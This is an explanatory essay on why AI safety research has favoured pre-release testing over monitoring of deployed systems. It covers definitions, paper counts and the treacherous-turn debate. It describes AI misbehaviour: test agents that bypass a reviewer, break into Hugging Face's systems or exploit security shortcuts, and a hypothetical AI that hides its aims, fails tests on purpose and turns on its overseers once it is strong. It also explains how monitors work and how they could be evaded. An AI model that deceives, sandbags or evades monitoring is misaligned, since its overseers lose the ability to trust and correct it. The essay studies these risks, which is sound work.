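# Why AI safety research put testing before release ahead of monitoring after it

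## What counts as evaluation and what counts as monitoring

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of it depends on knowing how a system behaves, which can be learned in two main ways. Developers and outside testers can test the system before anyone relies on it, which is called pre-deployment evaluation, or watch what it does once people are using it, which is called monitoring. Safety researchers have long put more effort into evaluation than into monitoring. How large that difference looks, and which explanations of it hold up, depends partly on what counts as each.

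A pre-deployment evaluation is any test of a model before it goes into use, usually to help decide whether and how to release it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model, which is the trained program itself, from the system that people use. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that testers can compare models. Others use red-teaming, in which people try by any means they can think of to make the model misbehave. A safety test is normally based on a threat model, an account of who or what causes a harm, by what steps, and how fast. If the threat is a criminal who wants help with malware, testers check what the model will do for him. They need to know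 what the model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful if the threat is a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

Monitoring is harder to define. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) based on workshops and a literature review, defines it as "any type of measurement", possibly continuous, after a system enters "at least partial working operation". Both parts of this definition are broad. A system could be in partial working operation during a trial with a handful of customers, or while a company's own staff use a model that the public has never seen. "Any type of measurement" includes reading user conversations, but also giving a set of exam questions to a model already on sale.

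Other definitions of monitoring require more. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues describes system monitoring as the inspection of systems while they are running, to find problems with performance or safety. Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, defines a monitoring system as one that flags output that fails to meet expectations set by people outside the system for a particular setting. In her example, a program that recommends treatments might be trained on data from several hospitals and perform well overall, but still conflict with the protocols of the hospital that installs it. Onnes contrasts monitoring with trying to establish in advance everything the program could do wrong, which would require going through every possible input. A monitor has to handle only the inputs that occur while the program is running.

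As that contrast shows, the NIST wording leaves out that testers choose the inputs in an evaluation, whereas in real use the inputs come from users and the system's environment. Monitoring is therefore best understood as measuring or inspecting a system's behaviour while it is in use. It relies on deployment data, meaning records of real use such as conversations, logs of what an AI agent did, error traces and incident reports. This definition still fits NIST's starting point, because use can begin before release. A developer that uses its own model for real work, often before the public has access, has an internal deployment that it can already monitor.

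### One model from training to general release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, went through all the usual stages in public view. It began with what an OpenAI executive described to Fortune (2026) as the company's largest training run by far, on more than 100,000 processors at one site in Texas. Evaluation starts at this stage, before anyone uses the model. Developers typically alternate between further training and testing until the results meet their specification. They can also supervise the training itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in certain training runs, during which the company tightened network controls and expanded its monitoring of the training environment. Logs from such runs show how a model behaves during training, but contain no information about how it serves users.

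The tests before release were mostly about hacking. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the test material might have been in the model's training data, so it built a private version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While working on those, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another set of tests, testers gave models the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation and deliberately left open a shortcut through the surrounding security infrastructure. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried the shortcut in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra tried it in none.

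An evaluation can create a rare and dangerous situation on demand, with the right answer known beforehand, and put two models through it. But the system tested may differ from the one released. OpenAI's hacking results reflect a special level of access, not the configuration ordinary customers get, and the bait tests ran with the cyber safeguards switched off or only observing. The tests also cover only the situations that somebody thought to build. Six days after launch, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports its test results, to state that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

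Monitoring can begin with internal use, before a model is released. The best public figures come from OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents, models that write and run software for its staff, and they predate Astra. According to IT Brief UK, the company had by then run the system for five months over tens of millions of agent runs. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, though many of those alerts came from staff who were deliberately attacking the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for things like coherent scheming (a model covertly working towards its own ends). The lack of highest-level alerts doesn't establish much by itself. OpenAI's evidence that the monitor works is that it flagged everything employees had separately reported, so it may have missed behaviour that employees also failed to notice.

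Still, these records contain long tasks, vague instructions, and code that somebody actually needed, none of which a test designer put there. But they contain little use by the public, and a developer's staff probably includes few fraudsters or lonely teenagers.

In a limited release, outsiders use the model, but the developer selects them. OpenAI first gave Astra to a restricted set of organisations and let only a small group of testers use it for advanced security work. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that OpenAI planned to watch how the model performed among them and to widen access once it was confident that it had "the right calibration" between helping defenders and preventing misuse. A developer can learn a good deal from such a group about whether its safeguards obstruct legitimate work, but much less about determined abuse, because it picked these users for being trustworthy.

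Once a model is generally released, the developer no longer selects its users. OpenAI promised Astra to its paying subscribers and to outside software developers within days, in a version that refuses advanced hacking tasks. At this stage, monitoring can detect misuse by strangers, failures too rare to appear in a small trial, and uses that nobody foresaw. But conversation logs don't show whether users believed the answers or what they did with them. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners often cannot see how third-party applications use a model's output, and that even Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations with its Claude models cannot definitively establish what a user intended. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be unable to see any use of their models after general release.

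### Four jobs under one name

Monitoring can mean any of four jobs, and a company can do one well while neglecting the rest.

The oldest and most familiar kind of monitoring checks whether a system still works. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) describes the basic difficulty. During development, engineers can score a model against held-back data with known answers, but once the model is live, new cases arrive without answers. A lender that uses a model to predict defaults can't compute its accuracy on the day it makes the loans, because it must wait to learn which borrowers default. Mougan Navarro proposes an indirect check, which compares the features that drive the model's predictions now with those that drove them in training and treats a marked change as a warning. This kind of monitoring looks for drift, a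 change in inputs, or in how inputs relate to correct outputs, that makes earlier test results unreliable. It also covers outages and slow responses, and none of these problems requires anyone to have bad intentions.

Detecting misuse by users is different because the observer is looking for a person, and the model itself may be working perfectly. OpenAI describes several layers of defence for Astra: the model's trained refusals, then classifiers (smaller programs that sort text or activity into permitted and suspect), then slower detection work away from the live conversation. It has also widened the context its monitors take in for accounts it judges high-risk, since a user can split a harmful project into pieces that each look innocent.

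Monitoring for misbehaviour by the model looks for cases where the user is innocent and the model does something without authority. OpenAI treats this as a separate route to harm from misuse and runs a separate monitor for it on Astra. The monitor is a set of classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and can halt a task automatically. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may then have to review the action before the model continues. In software connected directly to the model, the task stops. This monitoring has a difficulty that a search for drift does not, because part of the evidence is the model's own written reasoning, and a model that could tell it was being observed might behave differently.

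The remaining job is measuring effects on people. Each conversation may look harmless, and the harm, if there is any, appears only across many users or over months. Bengio and colleagues report, for example, that tens of millions of people use AI companion apps and that a small share of them show patterns of growing loneliness and withdrawal from others. A filter on single messages would not find these patterns. An investigator would have to follow the users themselves, and much of the relevant evidence lies outside the developer's records.

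These kinds of monitoring detect different things. Suppose an automatic reviewer blocks a coding agent's command, and the agent exploits a badly configured setting to get around the reviewer and finish the task. OpenAI built a pre-release test around this situation. After release, a check on whether the system still works would record a success. A misuse detector would flag nothing, because the user asked for something ordinary. A study of effects on people would probably miss it too. Only a monitor aimed at the model's own conduct would catch it.

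NIST's categories divide monitoring differently from these four jobs. Rao and colleagues list six: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Functionality and operations together cover whether a system works, and human factors and large-scale impacts cover most effects on people. But security includes both outsiders who attack or abuse a system and models that scheme against their overseers, two problems that involve different evidence. Counting papers on "security monitoring" would therefore overstate how much work has gone into watching for misaligned models. Sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, falls under human factors, though it is a fault in the model's behavior as well as an influence on people. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap, and the four jobs do too.

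### Hard cases

An activity is an evaluation if the observer would have seen the same thing even if the system had no users, inside or outside the company. Otherwise, it is monitoring. This is a better test than whether the activity takes place before or after launch.

A researcher who puts the same 500 questions to a commercial model every month and plots the scores is carrying out an evaluation after release, although NIST's wording would class it as monitoring because the measurement is made after deployment. The scores would be the same if the model had no customers, so the researcher can't learn from them what people ask the model to do or how well it responds. The test is still useful because it can reveal that the developer has changed the model without announcing it. Rao and colleagues list when to repeat such tests, and what should trigger a repeat, among the unsettled questions.

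Some work combines evaluation and monitoring. After agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI checked whether the safeguards on its public products would have stopped them and concluded that they would have. A developer can also replay recorded requests from real use to a new model before release. Monitoring supplies the requests, but the replay is an evaluation because nobody receives or relies on the new answers.

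What OpenAI planned to do with Astra's first customers counts as monitoring, even though wider release lay ahead, because the evidence would come only from organisations doing their own work. A staged release resembles an evaluation in purpose, since the developer uses early customers' experience to decide how far to release the model.

A beta test can be evaluation or monitoring, depending on what the volunteers are asked to do. A company that gives 200 volunteers a list of tasks and asks them to break the product is running an evaluation. If it instead gives them early access to use in their ordinary work and reads the logs, it is monitoring. Many beta programmes do some of both, in which case it is best to classify the records separately.

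Classifying by release date is most misleading for an agent that does real work inside its developer before launch. By date, any observation of it would be pre-deployment, but engineers already depend on its output and it acts on real systems, so a mistake has consequences at once. NIST's definition covers such an agent because it is in partial working operation. Lawmakers have also begun to recognise this stage. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of deception, cites a California law, Senate Bill 53, that requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already criticised safety policies for centring on tests before public release.

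The Hugging Face break-in is a hard case for this test. The agents responsible were taking part in a hacking evaluation, and no customer or employee was relying on their work, so the exercise was an evaluation throughout. But the damage was real, and OpenAI did not know of it until a week later, according to Fortune. Scores could not have revealed it, so somebody had to inspect what the agents were doing on the network, which is much the same work as monitoring an agent in live use. Classing that inspection as evaluation is slightly awkward, but the logs from such a run contain no evidence about how the model behaves when people use it.

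## How large the imbalance in research has been

Several groups have counted AI safety papers by subject and found far more work on building and testing models than on how models behave in use. But none of them directly compared pre-deployment evaluation with monitoring. The size of the gap depends on what each group counted, and the counts include very little work on some kinds of monitoring.

### Papers from companies and universities

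*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a direct comparison. The team collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research, and the rest from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. To find the safety and reliability papers, the team searched titles and abstracts for about two dozen words such as "risk", "alignment" and "testing", then had a language model check the matches. That left 1,178 papers, 795 academic and 383 corporate, which a language model sorted into eight subjects.

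Testing and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) dominated the companies' research, and work on both grew quickly. The risks of models already on the market remained a low priority.

The sorting rules probably exaggerate this contrast. Each paper could go under only one subject, and none of the eight subjects was monitoring. The alignment category had "pre-deployment" in its name, so every paper in it counted as pre-deployment work, including some on sycophancy. The word search also favoured papers on testing. A benchmark paper could qualify through "evaluation" or "benchmarking", but the list didn't include "monitoring", "incident" or "drift", so a monitoring paper had to mention something else, such as safety or oversight, which most of them probably did.

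Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of corporate papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of academic ones (217 of 3,578) dealt with high-risk uses of AI. They weighted the counts by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of ten counts as a fifth of an OpenAI paper.

But this count is of papers on certain topics, which may or may not be monitoring studies. Strauss and colleagues searched for words in eight areas, including medicine ("hospital", "clinician"), finance, misinformation, copyright and what they call behavioural risks ("sycophancy", "persuasion", "addictive"). A paper that scores models on financial exam questions would match, even though it doesn't study anyone using them. Their own examples of behavioural papers include Google DeepMind's tests of whether models could persuade and deceive people, which are evaluations. The search would also miss a study of a million real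 conversations about cookery, because the topic is outside the eight areas.

The percentages are also shares of all generative AI research, most of which has nothing to do with safety. Strauss and colleagues report the proportion of papers in each area that counted as safety work, from 18% in finance to 94% in copyright. Applying those proportions to the paper counts suggests that roughly one in six safety papers covered high-risk topics, or about 114 of some 690 after weighting. This is only an estimate, since a paper can match more than one area, but it is well above the headline figures.

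Strauss and colleagues gave the study's testing and evaluation papers to two chatbots, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, and concluded in a footnote that only around 15–35% dealt substantively with post-deployment issues. If that's right, this group had about two to six pre-deployment papers for each post-deployment one.

The procedure was rough, however. Both chatbots left a large share of the papers unclassified, and Claude assigned most of its leftovers to the pre-deployment side only when the researchers pushed it. Post-deployment work, as o3 defined it, included user studies as well as live monitoring and telemetry (data that software sends back automatically while people use it). A user study might involve volunteers trying out a prototype in a laboratory, so even the 15% may include work that isn't monitoring. The check also excluded papers under other subjects, such as security,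 which might include studies of real misuse.

Strauss and colleagues found only four papers in their database on moderation and filtering, which deployed chatbots rely on every day. Judging by their titles, none of the four is about monitoring chatbots. Two describe how Google screens advertisements, one studies bots that help moderate open-source software projects, and one is about people who moderate toxic text.

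The data end in March 2025, so they miss most of the recent work on monitoring. They also leave out much of what companies do. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, in which companies publish many of their pre-deployment test results. Monitoring is probably even less visible, because companies keep most usage records private. Google DeepMind's published output also fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, perhaps because the company was withholding work from competitors. Published papers therefore understate both testing and monitoring, and it's hard to say which they understate more.

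### Papers at the main conferences

Other researchers have counted papers at the large machine-learning conferences, which publish complete lists of what they accept. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Silva was studying how far safety research addresses harm to Black communities. Monitoring was incidental to that question, so Silva had little reason to make it look rare.

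Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers over the whole period, 18 (0.8%) were mainly about monitoring. Red-teaming accounted for 422, evaluations of harm and trustworthiness for 91, and auditing for 13. Another 11 were on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could enable severe harm, such as by helping to build a weapon. If all of these count as testing, there were about 30 testing papers for each monitoring paper. But red-teaming papers often present a new method of attack rather than assess a particular model, and without them the ratio falls to about six to one.

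A further 124 papers were about safeguards, a category that presumably includes filters on what goes into and comes out of a model. Counting all of them as monitoring would reverse the result, with 142 monitoring papers against 115 testing papers if red-teaming is still left out. However, a researcher can design a filter and score it on a benchmark without observing real users, and Silva's figures suggest that researchers usually work this way. Automated metrics appeared in 93.8% of safety papers, while only 0.8%, or about 17 papers, drew on evidence from deployed systems. Some of the 18 monitoring papers may be laboratory work too, since Silva doesn't define monitoring and groups it with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

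Research on AI ethics used evidence from deployed systems about six times as often as safety research did. Silva found such evidence in 4.8% of 4,226 ethics papers, or about 200 papers, compared with 17 safety papers. Silva also cites an older example, a 2019 study of a health algorithm already in use that referred too few Black patients for care. Measuring a live system's effects on people was a kind of monitoring, though the study's authors and safety researchers would not necessarily have called it AI safety.

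Conference papers are a poor guide to total effort. Companies now commonly run dangerous-capability evaluations before releasing a model, but in Silva's figures these evaluations were even rarer than monitoring studies. The results mostly appear in company reports, which Silva excluded along with journals, workshops and preprints. Silva also left out conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, and including them would probably have widened the gap.

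The measured imbalance also depends heavily on how safety is defined. Silva used a narrow definition, centred on highly capable systems and catastrophic risks, and put the reliability of deployed models in a separate class, which would include most research on drift. Silva compared the results with an earlier classification of many of the same papers. Of the papers that the earlier researchers had called safety, Silva put only 27% in the safety class and another 31% in the reliability class.

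For *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) searched the titles of 28,560 papers accepted at three conferences between 2023 and 2025. Among the papers on alignment, 58–64% tried to make models safe through training, and 5–8% dealt with protections that operate while an AI agent is running. These protections include permission checks, output filters, monitors of the agent's actions, and sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach. They estimate that there were 8 to 12 training papers for each paper on these protections, and training papers were more common at every conference in every year.

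Ng and colleagues were arguing for more of these protections, and they describe their counts as estimates, partly because some of the web pages they searched came back incomplete. Their ratio also doesn't measure research on testing, and it covers more than monitoring, since a sandbox can protect people without recording anything. It suggests that conference research neglected the whole period of use, not only monitoring. Even this finding should be discounted somewhat because, as they note, several well-known filters for language models appeared mainly in technical reports and documentation.

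*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) covers 262 papers on how to validate AI agents, four-fifths of them from 2025 or later. Only 14, or 5.3%, had "temporal" as their main dimension, compared with 105 for "behavioral" and 61 for "safety". "Temporal" suggests change over time, which would include drift, but each paper had only one main dimension, so some work on monitoring could be under another. A review of validation methods was also likely to include more work on testing than on monitoring. Still, the recent surge of research on agents doesn't seem to have reversed the imbalance.

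### How developed the monitoring research is

The literature on monitoring AI after release is small, and Rao and colleagues found its methods lacking when they examined them for NIST. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 outside experts and one for 157 people through NIST's AI Consortium. In all, about 200 outside experts took part, including model developers, businesses that deploy AI, academics and third-party evaluators.

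The NIST team also reviewed the literature, starting with 23 papers, then following their references and adding suggestions from the workshops until it had 87, with a cut-off in June 2025. Each paper had to describe a real case of monitoring or advance the science of measuring systems after deployment. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments and passages from the papers into six categories of monitoring and by the kind of problem they raised. The 87 papers don't measure how much monitoring research exists, because the team was looking for useful sources and didn't count evaluation papers for comparison.

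Five problems came up across the categories. The most basic was a lack of trusted methods and tools. One participant said that it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and public databases of AI incidents use different criteria. Organisations also had too little visibility into the systems and into what others had learned from theirs. AI was also changing so quickly that a standard written now might be inadequate in a year, and human reviewers struggle to keep up with a fast rollout. Incentives to monitor were weak because competition rewards speed and reporting an incident brings a company little benefit. Finally, monitoring costs money and needs specialists who are hard to hire.

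Rao and colleagues conclude that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary for monitoring are still "nascent", but they describe pre-deployment evaluations as common, though limited by their controlled settings. This supports the idea that monitoring lagged in maturity as well as volume. The two aren't directly comparable, however, because they didn't ask whether pre-deployment methods had been validated.

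Some of the six categories were more neglected than others. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have underexplored it. It also had the longest list of problems, including a poor understanding of who uses these systems and how using them changes people's behaviour. Security, by contrast, took up a larger share of the literature than of the comments. For functionality, participants were more concerned about how to measure than what to measure, and one obstacle they named was the lack of known correct answers for live cases.

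These differences partly reflect who came to the workshops and which papers the team began with. Terminology is another complication. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the findings in March 2026, calls AI monitoring "a vast and fragmented space", and Rao and colleagues suggest that useful methods may already exist in research that uses other terms. If so, a search for papers on "AI monitoring" will miss relevant work.

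### Which kinds of monitoring were behind

It is fairly safe to say that published safety research up to 2025 contained much more testing than observation of real use, because counts based on different papers and sorting methods all show an imbalance in that direction. The ratio is far less certain. Estimates of two to one and thirty to one are both defensible, depending on what counts as testing.

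The evidence of an imbalance is strongest for research on AI's effects on people. In Strauss and colleagues' data, only about 22 papers after weighting dealt with behavioural risks, and none covered addiction to AI systems or the relationships people form with them. Only 1.1% of the safety papers in Silva's count used data from human participants. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues had already proposed in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) that safety evaluation should cover human interaction and systemic impact as well as a model's capabilities. Researchers can study some human interaction before release by recruiting volunteers, but they can't observe a system's impact on society until society is using it.

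The conference literature included few papers on misbehaviour by the model itself, whether on testing before release or monitoring after it. Silva found 14 papers on scheming and deception, 11 on dangerous-capability evaluations, and two on AI control, which is research on limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. These counts are too small to give a meaningful ratio, but they suggest that academic research had barely begun to study how to watch for a misaligned model in use. A few dozen new papers would change that, so this part of the count is likely to become outdated first.

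The amount of work on misuse by users is harder to judge, because companies look for misuse as part of running their services and may never write a research paper about it. Strauss and colleagues cite a report in which Anthropic described people using Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of political bots. Anthropic could only have written it by monitoring real use. A shortage of papers on misuse is therefore weak evidence that little work is being done, though it leaves outsiders with little to check or build on.

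The counts don't establish an imbalance for drift and ordinary malfunction. Silva put most of the relevant research outside safety, and Strauss and colleagues considered only generative AI, which excludes much of the work on older predictive models such as those lenders use. Engineers were monitoring traditional machine-learning systems automatically before chatbots became common. Safety researchers could borrow their tools, although Rao and colleagues caution that these cover only a small part of what more advanced systems require.

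## The treacherous turn: why good behaviour might prove nothing

One proposed explanation for the shortage of monitoring research is that a dangerous AI would give monitors nothing to find. It would behave well while people could stop it, and pursue its real aims openly only once they couldn't. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called this the treacherous turn in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). If he was right, testing a misaligned model before release may achieve as little as monitoring it afterwards, so the argument can't by itself explain why researchers preferred testing.

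### Bostrom's argument

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, introduces the idea with a story. AI systems gradually take over the operation of trains, cars and military vehicles. Some cause serious accidents, but the accidents become rarer as the systems become smarter, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers developing a general AI then test it in a sandbox, and its behaviour inspires more confidence as its intelligence rises. They take the results as "a green light for the final step" and let it out, with disastrous consequences.

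For the turn to happen in this way, the AI must first have aims that its developers did not intend. Bostrom (2012) had already argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that it could. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants, so an AI would not be benevolent just because it was very capable. The AI's aims needn't be hostile, either. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful, charming and profitable. Later it works out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work more reliably.

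The AI must also know that people are observing it, and that what they see will affect whether they release it, alter it or shut it down. A chess program pursues checkmate, in a sense, but it can't try to deceive its programmers because it doesn't know they exist.

Cooperation then has to benefit the AI while it is weak. The Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn*, a short reference entry on a website for safety researchers, gives two reasons why it would. An agent that can't take what it wants by force may do better by trading and coordinating with others. Seeming friendly also gives its programmers less reason to shut it down or change its goals. Neither reason holds once the agent can overpower those it was cooperating with.

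Lastly, the AI must be able to judge when it has become strong enough, because an attack that comes too early gives it away.

If all of this is true, a safe AI and a patient, unsafe one will leave the same record of good behaviour. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher (2015) quotes Bostrom's prediction that the unfriendly AI will show its nature only "when it no longer matters whether we find out". Bostrom suggests that even poor results could mislead, because an AI might fail some of the harder tests on purpose to hide how capable it has become. Or it might malfunction in some reassuring way and accept being shut down, if it expects the engineers to trust their next system more and give that system similar goals.

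The AI with the happy sponsor is different because it has nothing to hide at first. It cooperates sincerely until it thinks of the electrodes. A test before that point would give an accurate picture of the AI at the time but would be a poor guide to what it would do later.

The sandbox trial in Bostrom's story is a pre-deployment evaluation, and the researchers are wrong to trust it. Earlier in the story, people monitor systems in use, and the falling accident rates they see mislead them too. Someone who accepts the whole argument should put little trust in observation of any kind and look for assurance in how the AI is designed.

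The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation devoted to the risks of advanced AI, worked in roughly this way. In *Superintelligence*, a review essay named after Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) writes that MIRI had hired young mathematicians to prove theorems inspired by co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's ideas about building a reliably friendly AI. Goertzel, himself an AI developer, found the work interesting but saw no practical implications in it yet. Research like this produces no benchmarks or usage logs. The treacherous turn may therefore help explain why some safety researchers paid little attention to monitoring, but it doesn't explain why others built so many tests.

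### What a passed test is worth

It is easy to overstate the argument and conclude that good behaviour is worthless as evidence. A small calculation shows what it is worth. Suppose that before any testing there is a 0.6 probability that a system is safe. There is a 0.3 probability that it is unsafe and careless, so that each test has an even chance of exposing it. The remaining 0.1 is the probability that it is unsafe and patient, and will pass every test. If the tests are independent of one another, then after *n* passes and no failures Bayes' rule gives:

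P(safe) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.1)

| Tests passed | Safe | Unsafe and careless | Unsafe and patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.176 | 0.118 |
| 2 | 0.774 | 0.097 | 0.129 |
| 5 | 0.846 | 0.013 | 0.141 |
| No limit | 0.857 | 0 | 0.143 |

Five passes raise the probability of safety from 0.6 to about 0.846 by almost ruling out the careless system. Further passes add very little, and no number of them can raise the probability above 0.6/0.7, or about 0.857.

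Meanwhile, the probability that the system is patient has risen from 0.1 to about 0.141, because a patient system would also pass every test. A safe system was six times as likely as a patient one at the start, and still is after a thousand passes.

The ceiling depends only on the ratio between the starting probabilities of a safe system and a patient one. If the safe system starts at 0.69 and the patient one at 0.01, the ceiling is about 0.986. If they start at 0.4 and 0.3, it is about 0.571. Two people who agree about every test result can therefore still disagree about whether the system is safe, and more results of the same kind won't resolve their disagreement.

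The calculation gives the same discouraging figures for monitoring if each "test" is a month of use without an incident and the patient system never causes an incident while it is weak.

### Danaher's objection

Danaher, a law lecturer in Galway when he wrote his paper, worried that Bostrom's reasoning proves too much. He compared it to sceptical theism, a position in the philosophy of religion. Some atheists point to terrible suffering that seems to serve no purpose, such as a deer dying unseen in a forest fire, and infer that it probably serves none, which would count against the existence of a good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists reply that people know too little to infer this, since God may have reasons beyond their understanding. Critics answer that if apparently pointless suffering may always serve some greater good, a sceptical theist who finds an injured child in the woods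 can't be confident that helping is right.

Danaher compares the people who want to test an AI before releasing it to the atheists. The testers infer that an AI is benevolent if it seems benevolent over many trials in a realistic environment. Bostrom argues that this does not follow, because the AI may have a longer-term plan than people can understand.

Danaher saw a problem with this too. If an AI can hide its intelligence as well as its aims, some existing system might already be dangerous. He wrote that, on that reasoning, Google's self-driving car and IBM's Watson, a program best known for winning a television quiz, might be "merely biding their time". He saw two ways to respond. One is to treat the conclusion as absurd and reject the idea behind it, much as people ignore David Hume's point that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow. The other is to accept the conclusion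 and become far more worried than Bostrom, to the point of shutting down all AI research. Danaher declined to choose between them, and asked what standard a mere possibility should meet before people act on it.

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, replied that people can be confident about existing projects because they know a good deal about how those systems work. In a later summary for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Danaher conceded that he had overstated the point. He still thought that developers seriously trying to build a superintelligent AI could cross the threshold without noticing, because they had no good idea what to look for.

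Sotala's reply fits the calculation above. Watson almost certainly had no understanding of its situation, so the probability that it was a patient deceiver was close to zero, and a good test record could make its safety close to certain. The same record should be weaker evidence of safety for a system that can plan and reason about its developers.

The comparison with Hume is also weaker than it looks, because Bostrom doesn't doubt every inference from the past to the future, as Hume did. His doubt applies only when the thing being observed might notice the observer and gain by deceiving him. A tax inspector can similarly distrust accounts that a company has prepared for his visit without distrusting past experience in general.

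Danaher's question about standards is harder to answer. Goertzel accepts that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn, but sees no reason to think it especially likely. He complains that Bostrom leaves readers thinking doom is probable when the arguments show only that it is possible. This is a dispute about the 0.1 in the calculation. Danaher notes that a risk of 0.05 or 0.1 might justify serious concern when human survival is at stake, while an infinitesimal one would not. Whether concern is justified therefore depends largely on the probability of a treacherous turn, which passed tests can't establish.

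### Karnofsky and Yampolskiy on what observation can show

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, brought these worries to a broader audience in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. He wished that AI safety research were more like car safety research. Crash tests give a fairly good idea of what happens in real crashes, and test drives on quiet roads reveal most steering faults. If a fault gets through anyway, the usual result is a handful of accidents, a recall and a better design. Car makers can learn from testing before sale and from experience after it.

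He gave four reasons why AI may be different. He named one after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while concealing his use of drugs. Suppose developers change how they train an AI and then catch it deceiving people less often. The AI may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving people or at predicting when somebody would catch it.

Karnofsky thought this last result could be useful, because if people audited AI systems in many real situations, an AI that was honest whenever it might be caught would have to be honest much of the time. This amounts to an argument for monitoring, since the audits have to take place where the AI is working. A company that tested its models carefully before release and never checked them again would not get this benefit.

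Audits don't help with what Karnofsky called the King Lear problem. Shakespeare's king gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him, and learns what they think of him only after he has given up power. Similarly, developers can observe how an AI behaves while they can still modify it or shut it down, but they have no clean way to test how it would behave if it could disempower them. An AI with that much power would no longer need to pass an audit.

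Karnofsky's other two problems concern the systems researchers can study. When he wrote, AI systems weren't capable enough to deceive their supervisors in the way he feared, so studying them was like studying human medicine using only mice. He expected this problem to be temporary, and suggested deliberately training models to deceive so researchers could examine them while the stakes were low. Experiments on whether models recognise tests have since made the problem less severe. His other problem was that AI systems far more capable than people might defeat any method that had worked on weaker ones, without anyone noticing.

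Karnofsky's most important disagreement with Bostrom is about how well inspecting an AI's internal workings would expose deception. Bostrom expected that a clever enough AI would suspect such surveillance and adjust its thinking. Karnofsky accepted that this was possible, but considered it "quite a bit harder" than behaving deceptively. If he is right, interpretability research could distinguish safe systems from those waiting for a chance to misbehave, even when both behave well. Developers could use such methods before release or while a model is in use, so this possibility doesn't favour testing over monitoring either.

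In *On monitorability of AI* (2024), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that reliable monitoring of advanced AI is impossible. One of his reasons is the treacherous turn. He argues that an AI that has always cooperated might still turn on people at any point, so its past conduct can't guarantee its future conduct. He also argues that people react too slowly to supervise fast systems, that an AI may change its behaviour when it knows somebody is watching, and that large models acquire abilities nobody predicted.

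His conclusion depends heavily on an unusual definition of monitorability as the ability to predict an AI's advanced capabilities and unsafe effects before they occur. In his formal version, a monitor must match every possible input to the right combination of potential capabilities. Ten capabilities allow 1,024 combinations, and an advanced AI might have far more than ten. It is plausible that nobody could do this perfectly. But ordinary monitoring of a system in use can be valuable without predicting anything, because it can detect problems once they start, as a smoke alarm does with fires.

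Some of Yampolskiy's evidence supports monitoring in this ordinary sense. He quotes Ganguli and colleagues, who observed that a model's capabilities may remain unknown until someone supplies an input that brings them out. Millions of users are more likely to find that input than a team of testers. He also warns that observing a general AI during training won't reveal everything it can do after deployment, which is a reason to doubt pre-deployment evaluation. And he favours an AI observatory, a central body that would monitor advanced systems and their effects on society. His paper is better read as a warning against relying on observation alone than as an argument for less monitoring.

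### Where the premises could fail

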